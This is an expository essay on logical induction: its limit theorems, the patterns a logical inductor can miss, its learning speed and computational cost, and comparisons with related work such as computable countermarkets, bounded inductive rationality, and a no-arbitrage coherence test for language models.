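The trader never spends more than $1. Because the deductive process never refutes φ, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1, and the trader's net worth there grows without limit. The market price therefore can't sink to zero.

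This trader never collects any money, and its profits exist only in worlds that arithmetic can't rule out. Those profits still count, because a trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over every day and every plausible world, has a lower bound but no upper bound. If only collected money counted, the market could become certain of φ or of its negation for no reason.

The final distribution gives the sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" a probability below 1, because some of the probability goes to completions that contain a "proof" of a contradiction whose length is a non-standard number, larger than 1, 2, 3 and every other ordinary number. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that the deductive process never reveals evidence against such numbers. The final distribution is a complete world model in that it covers every sentence, but it includes many completions that are false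 of the ordinary numbers.

Non-Dogmatism doesn't cover theories that need infinitely many axioms, such as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. If a market based only on pure logic gave each Zermelo–Fraenkel axiom an independent 50% chance, the probability that they all hold would be zero. A stronger theorem, Uniform Non-Dogmatism, guarantees that if a program can list a set of sentences and they are consistent with the market's theory, the final distribution gives a positive probability to all of them being true together.

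### How far from certainty?

The **Occam Bounds** say how far from certainty an undecidable sentence must stay. Let κ(φ) be the prefix complexity of φ, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ,

P∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't refute φ, and

P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C · 2^(−κ(φ)) if the theory doesn't prove φ.

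A sentence that takes 20 bits to describe has a final price of at least about a millionth of C, unless the theory refutes it. The theorem doesn't give a value for C.

The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of any sentence φ that costs less than 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on each sentence. These amounts add up to at most $1 over all sentences. No algorithm can compute κ, but the trader can use estimates of 2^(−κ(φ)) that start too low and improve with time.

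If no constant C worked, then for every k some unrefuted sentence would eventually be cheap enough for trader k to buy its full k + 1 shares. In a plausible world where that sentence is true, the trader would be up at least k dollars. A single trader can combine traders 4, 16, 64 and so on, with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It can lose at most $1, while the weighted gains can reach $2, $4, $8 and more. This combined trader would exploit the market, so some C must work.

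### The limit as a predictor of bits

The final distribution can also predict observations. Suppose the language has extra symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, …, about which the theory says nothing, and let bₙ mean "the nth bit is 1". The probability that a sequence begins 01101 is then the final price of

"not b₁, and b₂, and b₃, and not b₄, and b₅".

Given the first five bits 01101, the predicted probability that the sixth bit is 1 is the final price of 011011 divided by the final price of 01101.

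Garrabrant and colleagues compare this predictor with the universal semimeasure M, the mixture over all programs behind Solomonoff's predictor. They prove that P∞ **dominates** M, which means that for some constant C > 0 and every finite string x,

P∞(x) ≥ C · M(x).

In terms of surprise, P∞ does worse than M by at most log₂(1/C) bits in total, however long the sequence.

The proof again uses traders that each spend at most $1. Trader k buys shares in "the sequence begins with x" whenever they cost less than 1/(2(k + 1)) of its current estimate of M(x). If the bits followed M, each dollar spent would return at least 2(k + 1) dollars on average. Some sequence must return at least that average, and every sequence stays plausible because the theory doesn't constrain the bits. If P∞ didn't dominate M, no single limit would hold for all these traders' gains, and combining the traders would again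 exploit the market.

M doesn't dominate P∞ in return, because M gives probability zero to the set of all completions of Peano arithmetic, while P∞ gives it a positive probability. If we number the sentences of arithmetic, we can write a completion as an infinite sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth sentence is true. A program can list the requirements that such a sequence must meet, so P∞ gives the set a positive probability by Uniform Non-Dogmatism.

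Suppose M gave the set of completions a probability of 10%. Some finite list of opening strings covers all the completions and has a total probability of at most 12%. A program could take any sentence and examine longer and longer continuations of those openings, adding up probability under M until it had found 8%. It would then answer "true" or "false", whichever had more of that probability. If it answered "false" to a theorem, at least 4% would belong to sequences that label the theorem false. That would leave at most 8% for the completions, contradicting the assumption that they have 10%. The program would therefore answer "true" to every theorem and, by the same reasoning, "false" to every refutable sentence.

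No program can do this. Gödel's methods give a sentence φ that amounts to "the program answers 'false' to φ". If the program answers "false", arithmetic can prove this by tracing the computation, so φ is a theorem and the answer is wrong. If it answers "true", arithmetic can refute φ in the same way, so that answer is also wrong.

The argument works against M because a program can approach M's probabilities from below, so any probability it has found is a guaranteed minimum. LIA's prices can go down as well as up, so today's price is not a guaranteed minimum for the final one. The result also shows why conditioning M on one more axiom each day wouldn't produce a good reasoner about arithmetic. The probability of all the axioms so far would shrink to zero, and the conditional probabilities might then not be well-behaved.

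### What LIA has on any one day

These theorems all describe prices after infinitely many days. On any one day, LIA gives all but finitely many sentences a price of zero, so a sentence and its negation can both have a price of zero.

The prices that LIA does set may also be inconsistent with each other. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an inductor that hasn't learned by day 17 how "and" works for two sentences, φ and ψ. That day, it might price ψ at 1 cent and "φ and ψ" at 12 cents. Dividing the second price by the first gives a probability of 1,200% for φ given ψ, so they cap conditional probabilities at 100%. An inductor can even set every price to zero on day 23 and still meet the criterion, which allows any finite number of bad days.

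Even a coherent list of prices usually isn't a complete world model. If φ and ψ cost 50 cents each and "φ and ψ" isn't on the list, the two sentences might always have the same truth value, or they might never be true together. Many distributions fit such a list, so it is more like one of Kosoy's incomplete models, provided the missing sentences are treated as unpriced rather than priced at zero.

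No program could compute the whole distribution of final prices. By Limit Coherence and Non-Dogmatism, a sentence has a final price of exactly $1 if and only if it is a theorem. If a program could compute final prices to any precision, one could decide whether a sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while computing its final price ever more precisely. Eventually one would either find a proof or find that the price is below $1. But no algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of Peano arithmetic. LIA computes a series of prices that approaches the final price, but it doesn't compute how close they are.

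### Two ways to read the limit

There is a good case that a logical inductor never has a complete world model. Its beliefs on any day are finite and possibly inconsistent, and the complete model is uncomputable. LIA also sets prices from the traders' orders without using the final distribution, which only describes what the prices converge to.

Garrabrant and colleagues lean toward yes. They take Limit Coherence to justify calling the prices probabilities, and they describe logical inductors as a computable approximation to a distribution that dominates the universal semimeasure M. This is right for any finite set of questions. For any thousand sentences, for example, there is a day after which every price stays within 1 cent of the complete model's probability.

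But there is no day by which every sentence's price is close to its final value, because on any day LIA prices some theorem at zero although its final price is $1. In the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, one commenter calls this kind of convergence a problem, despite thinking asymptotic theories are worth studying. Another rejects a comparison of LIA to a bot that writes every possible string of characters in arbitrary order, arguing that simple traders should be more useful than complicated ones.

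Coherence in the limit is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 already achieved it. A reasoner could price both "prg(7) = 0" and "prg(7) = 1" at $1 until the program finished running, then correct itself, and still be coherent in the limit. Logical inductors stand out because they learn patterns in a timely manner, which requires the traders' small pieces of knowledge rather than a complete model.

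Still, the limit theorems show that the prices of any fixed set of sentences must become consistent with one another in the limit, because some trader could profit endlessly from a contradiction that persisted. Timely learning of separate patterns would not guarantee this, since a collection of specialists could contradict one another forever even if each was reliable on its own subject.

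## Which patterns can it miss?

A logical inductor can miss many regularities. Some take too long to compute, and some give a trader its answers too late. Others never earn a trader money, or stop doing so after a while. In one sense it still misses no patterns, because a pattern is by definition something that a logical inductor has to learn, and these regularities fall outside that definition.

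### Sentences about today's price

Gödel's diagonal lemma, the tool behind the incompleteness theorems, makes it possible to write sentences that refer to themselves. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence

"the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents".

The market is computable, so χₙ can eventually be settled by running the market's program up to day n and looking at the price. But the market has to set the price before that. If the price is 40 cents, χₙ is true and buyers gain 60 cents a share, while if the price is 60 cents, χₙ is false and sellers gain 60 cents a share.

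Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents. If the price were 49 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, holding at most one unsettled share at a time, and gain at least 51 cents whenever a share settled. To keep its strategy continuous, the trader can shrink its order gradually as the price rises just above 49 cents. A similar seller would profit if the price kept reaching 51 cents. The argument works for any margin, however small, so the price must approach 50 cents.

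Even at a price of 49.9999 cents, the sentence is true and a share gains about 50 cents, so the price is still inaccurate. To take advantage of this, a trader has to buy just below 50 cents and sell just above it. But its order must change continuously with the price, so it passes through zero in between, and the market can set its price there. In LIA, MarketMaker limits the traders' combined gain on day n to 2⁻ⁿ dollars whether χₙ is true or false. At a price near 50 cents, each share bought or sold gains about 50 cents in one of those two cases, so the combined order can be at most about 2 × 2⁻ⁿ shares. On day 20, that is about two millionths of a share.

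The same result holds for other thresholds. If each sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 80 cents, the price converges to 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a very precise brain scanner, who asks how confident you are in the claim "You will be less than 80% sure of this claim at ten o'clock tomorrow." If you become very confident, the claim looks false and your confidence should drop. Once it drops, the claim looks true again. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will read above or below it.

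A logical inductor is usually accurate about its own prices. By the Introspection theorem, if the price of a sentence on day n lies inside some range, the market learns to assign that fact a probability near 1 on the same day. The theorem excludes prices very near the edge of the range, and the price of χₙ is always near the edge.

### A slower trader

Now suppose a trader has more time, so it can run the market's program to find the exact price q of χₙ on day n before writing its order. It buys one share if q is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. The order counts as continuous because it is a fixed number rather than a formula that depends on the price.

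If q is below 50 cents, the trader buys χₙ, which is true, and gains 1 − q, or more than 50 cents. If q is 50 cents or more, it sells χₙ, which is false, and keeps the whole price of at least 50 cents. Before the sentence settles, the trader can never be down more than 50 cents on the trade. If it finishes each trade before starting the next, it risks at most 50 cents in total and earns at least 50 cents a trade forever.

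This trader exploits the market, but it isn't efficiently computable, so the criterion doesn't protect against it. If a logical inductor could compute its prices for these sentences in polynomial time, the trader would be efficiently computable and would exploit that inductor, which the criterion rules out. So no logical inductor can price all of these sentences in polynomial time.

The problem remains under a different time limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition, and a market could be built to withstand exponential-time traders instead. That market would still include sentences about its own prices, and a trader with enough time to compute those prices would beat it in the same way.

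A logical inductor can sometimes anticipate this kind of mistake. Let ωₙ be the sentence that its own price on a certain later day will be below 50 cents. On day n, the market learns to give ωₙ almost no chance of being true conditional on that later price being exactly 50 cents, which is correct, and a probability of about 50% conditional on the price being extremely close to 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as desirable. The market generally trusts its future prices, but it doesn't have to for sentences like these.

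### Answers that come too late

A trader fast enough to spot a pattern still has to find out whether its bets were right. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with sentences that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in the kth cluster states that the digit of pi at position Ack(k,k) is even, so the sentences in a cluster are either all true or all false. Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function.

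Counting digits from the decimal point, the sequence begins like this.

| Cluster | Sentences | Position of the digit | Digit | Sentences | Share of all sentences so far that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | false | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 | true | 91% |
| 3 | 100 | 61 | 5 | false | 9% |
| 4 | 1,000 | Ack(4,4) | unknown | unknown | 91% or 1% |

Each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so a single digit can swing the overall frequency from one extreme to the other. If the digits behave like coin tosses, the frequency never settles.

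A reasoner that can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50%, but its record will usually look badly calibrated. By the end of the second cluster, 91% of the sentences so far have been true, and by the end of the third, 9% have.

The usual standard for such a record is calibration, which means that about 80% of the claims a forecaster calls 80% likely should be true. **Recurring Calibration** describes how far a logical inductor meets this standard. It applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that all eventually settle. If infinitely many of them are priced between, say, 79 and 81 cents on their own day, and the share of those that are true converges, it converges to a value between 79% and 81%. If the share doesn't converge, it still keeps returning to that range or arbitrarily close to it.

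Calibration is a weak standard because a forecaster can cheat. Suppose only 60 of the 100 claims it called 80% likely were true. It can add 100 claims that it knows to be true and call those 80% likely as well. Then 160 of the 200 claims are true, which is exactly 80%, so the forecaster appears perfectly calibrated.

**Recurring Unbiasedness** is harder to cheat. It applies to every weighting of the kind used to define pseudorandomness. With tᵢ again 1 for a provable sentence and 0 for a refutable one, the bias of the market on the selected sentences is

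(w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The theorem says that this bias comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and that if it converges, it converges to zero.

To see why, suppose that from some day on, the average price of all the sentences so far is at least 5 cents too high. A trader picks a stretch of days a hundred times as long as everything before it and sells one share in total, split equally across those days. The earlier days are too few to account for the 5-cent gap, so the sale must earn at least 4 cents once every sentence has settled. After they settle, the trader starts again on a new, much longer stretch. It never risks more than $1, and its profits grow without limit.

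The clusters satisfy this theorem even though the market's record on them is not good. With every price at 50 cents, the bias is about −41 points after the second cluster and +41 points after the third. It passes through zero in between, which is all the theorem requires.

Statisticians would normally allow for correlated outcomes by judging each forecast given the earlier results. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this doesn't help much here, because there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of earlier results before the nth sentence. If the market had to calculate its price from a separate conditional probability for each set, small errors in exponentially many terms could make the price useless.

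A stronger guarantee holds when answers arrive in time. **Unbiasedness From Feedback** applies to weightings that select sentences far enough apart for a polynomial-time machine to work out whether each one is true before the market has to price the next. On such a selection, the bias converges to zero. For example, one could select a single sentence from a cluster, wait until its digit has been computed, then select a sentence from a later cluster. The market must become unbiased on these sentences even though its bias across all the sentences keeps swinging.

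### The right price without a good record

A trader can use the same spacing to make money. Suppose a fast method guesses the parity of the digits correctly 60% of the time. If a trader backs every guess by buying a whole share per sentence at 50 cents, it risks $5,000 on the fifth cluster and $50,000 on the sixth, so its possible losses have no limit. If it instead buys fractions of shares that add up to one share per cluster, it risks about 50 cents on each cluster it bets on and gains 10 cents on average. It can keep betting on a limited budget if it also skips clusters until its earlier bets settle.

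This is the idea behind the stronger theorem on pseudorandom sequences, **Learning Varied Pseudorandom Frequencies**. The theorem tests a sequence only with patient weightings. A weighting is patient if, for some computable schedule f, the total weight it puts on the days from n to f(n) never exceeds a fixed constant. If the nth sentence has settled by day f(n), no cluster can count for more than that constant, however many sentences it contains, so a million sentences about one digit give little more evidence than ten.

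If no patient weighting can pick out clusters that are true more or less than half the time, the market must price the nth sentence near 50 cents on day n. So the guarantee about the price itself is the one that still holds, provided the digits really are hard to predict. But the market still misses the pattern within each cluster. A learner that got answers promptly could see whether the first sentence in a cluster of a million was true, then predict the other 999,999.

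Some sequences have neither kind of protection. Garrabrant and colleagues write that the prices "might be pure guesswork" if the frequency of truth diverges, answers come late, and the sequence doesn't look random even under patient weightings.

### Truths that are never proved

Every sentence in the clusters is eventually proved or disproved, but some true sentences never are. For example, a program could search through all possible proofs in Peano arithmetic and halt if it finds a contradiction. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, "this program never halts" is true, but Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

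Suppose the market keeps the price of this sentence at 60 cents and a trader knows that the sentence is true. If the trader buys a share every day, it still doesn't exploit the market, because the sentence is undecidable and so the trader's possible loss grows without limit.

The trader might instead stop after ten shares. It risks only $6, but it can never be up more than $4. When a share settled, the patient traders of earlier sections got their money back and could bet again, but these shares never settle. The trader can sell its shares if the price rises, but that doesn't help if the price stays at 60 cents.

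At 5 cents the choice is the same, although $6 now buys 120 shares and the possible gain is $114. A trader can collect unlimited shares for a limited sum only if the price sinks towards zero, and the proof of Non-Dogmatism uses such a trader to show that the final price stays above $0. The theorem also shows that the price stays below $1, so the market must remain uncertain about this truth forever.

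Traders can still enforce relations among sentences like these, as in the earlier example where arithmetic proved "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. But no trader can make the market favor the true sentences over the false ones when arithmetic neither proves nor disproves them.

Programs show where the line falls. Provability Induction covers efficiently generated lists of programs that halt, and also lists of programs that provably run forever. For programs that run forever without a proof, the market has a weaker guarantee. If an efficient algorithm lists such programs and f is any computable function, then

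Pₙ("the nth program halts within f(n) steps") → 0.

The market learns not to expect these programs to halt within any computable time limit f, however fast f grows, but it keeps some probability on their halting eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues put these programs in a "don't hold your breath" category, which also includes some very slow programs that do halt.

Much the same is true of theories. Given an efficiently generated list of inconsistent theories, the market learns to assign a low probability to the nth theory's consistency by day n, even if the shortest proof of a contradiction is far too long to find by then. But no matching theorem shows that the market becomes certain that consistent theories are consistent.

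A different computable reasoner could avoid this limitation only by giving up something else. A human who has checked a rule in a billion cases tends to believe it, and in 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner should become certain of a true statement of the form "for every x, …" as it sees all the examples. But Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable method can do this and also have coherent beliefs in the limit. Sawin and Demski had proved a related result in 2013, with an even weaker form of coherence. The limitation may matter little to a reasoner that only needs to know what programs will do within some stated time.

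### Profits that run out

The fourth cluster is about the digit of pi at position Ack(4,4), which nobody can compute. Suppose the market prices all 1,000 sentences in the cluster at 50 cents, and one trader buys a share of each while another sells a share of each. Both traders are short, fast programs, and one of them makes $500.

The winning trader has a correct answer that the market lacks, but it uses that answer on only one cluster. Its profit stops at $500, so it doesn't exploit the market. No market could meet a criterion that forbade all profits, because whenever a market is uncertain about a sentence that will settle, either a buyer or a seller gains. A fast program can contain any finite list of lucky guesses, so the criterion has to allow the limited profits they earn. As a result, it also doesn't require the market to learn a regularity that holds for a million sentences and then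 stops.

A more general argument shows that no trader can profit on every sequence of prices. Svozil (2026), in *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading*, considers an ordinary asset whose price rises or falls by a fixed percentage each period. A trader is any program that always returns an exact number of shares to hold, given the prices so far, however long the computation takes. For each such trader, there is a computable sequence of prices on which it loses every time it holds a position.

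One can generate that sequence by running the trader's program on the prices so far. The next price falls if the trader holds shares and rises if it has sold borrowed shares. If the trader does nothing, the price alternately rises and falls. In Svozil's example, the price starts at 100 and moves by 10% each time. A trader that holds one share, then sells one borrowed share, then does nothing faces the prices 100, 90, 99 and 108.9. It loses 10, then 9, then nothing.

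Someone who knows these prices in advance can profit at every step, earning 10 + 9 + 9.9 = 28.9 by selling short before the fall and holding a share before each rise. Svozil proves that this is possible for every computable sequence of prices that changes at every step, because a trader can run the program that generates the prices and trade accordingly. Svozil presents the proofs as restatements of known ideas. The underlying method also gives, for any computable predictor of bits, a sequence that it always gets wrong, in which each bit is the opposite of the prediction.

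The self-referential sentences use this trick against the logical inductor. Each sentence χₙ is true if the inductor prices it below 50 cents and false otherwise. A computable Bayesian learner that had to predict the next bit would face the same kind of sequence. The inductor keeps its price so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can exploit the error.

### Why one market can still withstand every efficient trader

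LIA withstands all efficient traders at once, even though every trader can be beaten and so can every price program. This is possible partly because of the order in which the trader and the prices are chosen. Svozil fixes a trader first and then builds a sequence of prices against it, and another trader may do very well on the same sequence. No single sequence could make every trader lose, because a trader that always holds a share and one that is always short can't both lose when the price moves.

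A logical inductor must offer all efficient traders the same prices, but it only has to keep each trader's gains bounded if that trader's losses are bounded. It doesn't have to make the traders lose. For example, once "1+1=2" has been proved and costs $1, neither a buyer nor a seller gains anything. The payoffs also differ from those in Svozil's market, where the next price decides who wins, so whoever controls the prices controls the winnings. A logical inductor sets prices, but its traders' payoffs depend on which sentences are true, and it can't influence that except for sentences about its own prices.

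LIA is itself a known price program, so a trader can beat it by running it, as the slower trader described above does. Svozil allows traders unlimited computing time, whereas LIA only has to withstand traders with too little computing time to simulate it.

Adding the slower trader to LIA's list wouldn't help, because LIA would have to run the trader to set today's price, and the trader would have to run LIA to choose today's order. Svozil describes the same deadlock, in which a trader and a market each wait for a simulation of the other and neither ever finishes. LIA avoids the deadlock by stopping each trader's program when its time limit runs out.

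There are sequences that no computable trader can beat, but no program can produce them. Svozil restates a classical result that, for prices that move by a fixed percentage, the ups and downs are "computably random" exactly when every computable trader with limited credit has bounded gains on them. This is close to saying that no computable trader exploits them. A computable sequence is never computably random, because a trader can compute each move in advance, double its money each time, and turn $1 into $1,024 after ten moves. The slower trader similarly shows that, in logical induction, no computable market can withstand every computable trader.

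## How long does the learning take, and how big must the learner be?

A logical inductor's prices eventually reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could bet on. An agent that relied on those prices would need to know how many days this takes and how much computing each day requires, but the logical induction criterion sets no limit on either.

### Any finite stretch of days can be wrong

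If you replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property **Closure under Finite Perturbations**. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is.

The proof adapts a trader that exploits one market so that it exploits the other. Trades on the altered days can change the trader's net worth by at most a fixed amount, which can't turn an unlimited profit into a limited one. But the altered prices might also affect its later orders. Suppose a trader buys a number of shares each day equal to the price of φ in dollars on day 1, so half a share if φ cost 50 cents. If someone changes that price to zero, the trader never buys anything. The adapted trader avoids this by keeping the original prices for the altered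 days in its code and trading as if it had seen them.

No finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor, so the criterion is useless as a test of any actual reasoner. A market may be a logical inductor even if it has priced "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a billion days, and excellent prices over the same period wouldn't guarantee that it is one.

### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor whose theory can describe computations, no program can bound how long the inductor takes to learn each provable sentence. Such a program would take any sentence φ and any margin ε and output a day. If φ were provable, its price would stay above 1 − ε on every day after that.

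Their proof turns f into a test for theorems. Given a sentence φ, run two searches side by side:

- one looks for a proof of φ;
- the other looks for a missed deadline, meaning a whole number b and a day n after f(φ, 1/b) on which φ costs 1 − 1/b or less.

If φ is provable, the search for a proof succeeds and the search for a missed deadline finds nothing. If φ isn't provable, Non-Dogmatism keeps its final price below $1. If that price is 97 cents, for example, the price eventually stays below 98 cents, and the search for a missed deadline succeeds with b = 50. So exactly one search succeeds, and which one it is shows whether φ is a theorem. No algorithm can decide this for Peano arithmetic, so f can't exist.

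The result applies to any reasoner whose prices approach $1 for theorems but not for other sentences, so it isn't a specific weakness of logical induction. Even a reasoner that prices every sentence at $0 until it finds a proof, and at $1 afterward, has no computable schedule, because for any computable bound on proof length in terms of theorem length, some theorems have only longer proofs.

The same result also rules out a schedule for learning patterns, which would be more interesting because logical inductors are meant to get ahead of the proofs. For any theorem φ, the sequence φ, φ, φ, … is efficiently computable, and learning it in a timely manner means pricing φ near $1 from some day on. A program that gave a learning deadline for every efficiently computable sequence of theorems would therefore give one for every individual theorem.

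Someone might still prove an upper limit on how long one particular market takes to learn one particular pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between how long a market computes each day and how many days it needs to learn, but they leave the details open.

### A limit on errors without a date for the last one

LIA does have one computable limit. The trader at place k on its list, with a budget of b dollars, can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. This limits the number of costly mistakes, but not how long LIA can repeat a mistake while traders wait for their bets to settle.

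The limit wouldn't give a deadline even if every bet paid off at once. A trader could wait until it has verified a proof of φ and then buy a share on every day that φ costs 90 cents or less, immediately gaining at least 10 cents each time. If this trader is at place 20 on the list, LIA can price φ that low on at most about 63 million further days. Those days don't have to be consecutive, so the limit would allow the last of them to come a trillion years after the others.

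The limits are also enormous for any realistic trader. If LIA lists programs from shortest to longest, about a million come before the first program of 20 bits, so the limit on that program's gains, in dollars, has more than 300,000 digits. With a suitable coding of programs, the weights could halve with each extra bit of program length instead of with each place on the list, which would reduce the limit to about $6 million. The limit for a program of a few thousand bits would still be astronomical.

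### What LIA computes in a day

Each day LIA runs its traders, updates their budgets and searches for prices. The search alone is infeasible in practice. If the day's orders involve only ten sentences and LIA considers only prices in whole cents, each sentence has 101 possible prices. That makes about 10²⁰ price lists, and LIA has to check each one against 1,024 combinations of true and false. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because on day 20 the combined trader may gain at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

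Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall running time because it depends on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the fractions. They call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors aren't intended for practical use. They think LIA should be compared to Solomonoff's predictor, which nobody can run either, though its basic idea is now common in statistics and machine learning.

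### A large reasoner beating small ones?

One objection concerns LIA's size. Logical induction seemed promising for agents too small to model their world, but LIA simulates every trader it has to withstand. On this view, the theorems describe a large reasoner that outwits small ones, while a small agent has to deal with a world larger than itself.

The traders are parts of LIA, so the objection is wrong to treat them as its world. The world LIA has to predict is mathematics, and LIA is small compared with that. Since LIA is computable, one can write a program prg whose run on input n takes a million times longer than all of LIA's work up to day n. If prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2, LIA still learns to expect, by day n, that the run on input n will output one of these, long before it could have finished the run itself.

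A weaker form of the objection still holds. LIA is guaranteed to learn only patterns that far smaller programs could exploit. An agent with LIA's computing power might do much better by running one large, well-chosen program, but it would have no guarantee if it chose badly. Some gap between a logical inductor's computing power and its traders' is unavoidable, because the inductor can't price all the sentences about its own prices within the traders' time limit. But that doesn't explain why LIA's gap is so large.

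### What smaller traders would cost

One reply is to restrict the traders' computation until a market they can't exploit is small enough to run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the construction still works if traders are limited to n² steps or to linear time, although the market then learns fewer patterns.

A market with only linear-time traders could also fall further behind on the patterns it does learn. With polynomial-time traders, the market must eventually price the n²-th sentence of a learnable sequence correctly by day n. A linear-time trader may not even have time to write that sentence down. It can still skip ahead by a constant factor, so the market would have to keep up with any fixed number of new sentences a day, but not with a growing number.

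Some of the proofs would also fail. A trader's order is a formula in the prices, and if the order depends on what the trader already owns, the formula has to reconstruct those holdings from all the earlier prices. The trader used to prove Non-Dogmatism takes about n³ log n steps to write its order for day n. A market built to withstand only linear-time traders would not have to withstand this one, so the market's price for an undecidable sentence might fall to zero.

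The traders behind Limit Coherence are much faster. They need only about log n steps, because from some date on they place the same simple order every day. But they rely on prices that converge, and the trader that forces convergence writes about 3n equations for day n, which takes slightly more than linear time. These theorems might still be provable with faster traders.

Even with a smaller class of traders, LIA would need more computation than the traders do, because it would still list every trader in the class and search for prices by brute force. Cutting the list to a few thousand traders would save far more computation, but the guarantee of learning would cover only the patterns those traders exploit.

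### How much bigger must a learner be?

A related theory, presented in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), needs a much smaller gap. In each round, the learner chooses among several options and estimates the reward it will get. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner's own estimate, the learner must keep testing it by following its advice. The learner may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further short of what it promised. The learner's own estimates also mustn't be too high on average.

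Suppose each hypothesis may use about g(t) steps in round t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a learner can meet these requirements in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q is any function that grows without limit, however slowly. If q(t) is the base-2 logarithm of t, for example, the extra factor in round one million is only about 20. No learner can meet the requirements in only g(t) steps, so the learner needs more steps than its hypotheses, but only slightly more.

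This learner has an easier job than LIA because it estimates the reward from one choice at a time and never has to find prices for many sentences that balance all the traders' orders. But it doesn't provide a probability for every sentence, and it also has no deadline for learning a pattern. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the right odds for a bet on Goldbach's conjecture today, or the best use of ten hours on a particular computer. Their learner eventually treats distant binary digits of pi as fair coin tosses, but it doesn't have to do so at the start.

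Complexity theorists have studied a similar question in a setting with no infinite limit. *Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) starts from a target function that assigns a probability to every string of n bits. A simulator is a circuit meant to imitate the target. A distinguisher is another circuit that receives a random string and the result of a coin toss, whose bias is the probability that either the target or the simulator assigns to that string. The simulator fools the distinguisher if replacing the target with the simulator changes the distinguisher's chance of answering "yes" by at most ε.

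In 2009 Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved that for any target function, however complex, some simulator of size about s/ε² fools every distinguisher circuit of size up to s, to within a tolerance of ε. If ε is 10%, the simulator is about 100 times as large as the distinguishers, up to a constant factor, but it can still be far smaller than the function it imitates. LIA similarly needs more computation than its traders but less than it would take to settle every mathematical question.

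Dwork and Tankala's *Supersimulators* shows that a simulator can sometimes be smaller than the distinguishers it fools. For every target that outputs only 0 or 1, there is some size s at which a simulator no larger than s fools all distinguishers up to size s¹⁰⁰. Roughly speaking, a simulator can improve substantially only a limited number of times as it grows, so at some size even a huge increase would gain little. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025) has since replaced *Supersimulators* and uses these simulators as its main technical tool.

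The result is of limited help to a small agent because the right size depends on the target. For a tolerance of 10%, the theorem guarantees only that this size lies between n and n raised to the power 10³⁰⁰, so an agent can't count on being the right size for its world. Even if it is, the theorem establishes only that a good simulator exists, and the simulator's circuit may contain facts about the target that the agent would still have to learn.

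### New theories by exhaustive search

LIA's list of traders is also its only source of new ideas. Garrabrant and colleagues relate this to what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein developed general relativity, yet the theory gained strong support by explaining it. An ideal Bayesian could never become more confident in a theory this way, because it would have considered every hypothesis from the start and counted the evidence as soon as it appeared.

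A logical inductor is a little more like the astronomers, because it keeps finding new patterns in old data. LIA adds one new trader a day, and a trader that arrives on day 1,000 can use everything already settled to choose its first bets. But LIA doesn't reward the trader for explaining the old data. Its initial weight depends only on its place on the list, and it can earn little from settled sentences if the market already prices them correctly.

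Einstein's real achievement was to come up with the theory, and logical induction offers little help with that step. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that logical inductors invent their theories "by sheer brute force", by going through every polynomial-time method of detecting patterns. LIA doesn't use information about failed traders to choose new ones. A small agent wouldn't have enough computing power to search this way, so it would need some other source of promising traders.

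### Limited traders against language models

Allowing only a few simple kinds of bet is one way to make the idea practical. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) does this with language models, treating the probability a model gives to a claim as the claim's price. Each trader bets on a small group of logically related claims and stakes one unit in total. The measure of incoherence is the largest profit that such a trader can guarantee, whichever claims are true.

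For example, suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 70% and its negation 50%. A trader sells half a share of each for 60 cents in total and later owes exactly 50 cents, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. Or suppose the model gives the same claim 80% in one format and 50% in another. Buying half a share at the lower price and selling half at the higher one guarantees a profit of 15 cents. Either kind of bet can earn at most 50 cents.

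Because the test limits each bet to a group of at most two or three claims, a computer can find the best trader in polynomial time. But checking whether all of a model's probabilities are consistent with one another is NP-complete, so no fast method for it is known.

Dragonevskiy tested four small models with 600 groups of claims about real and fictional things. Some groups paired a claim with its negation or a paraphrase, while others used claims joined by "and" or chains of comparisons. The models answered in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. The numbered answers were unreliable, so the comparison across formats uses only the other two.

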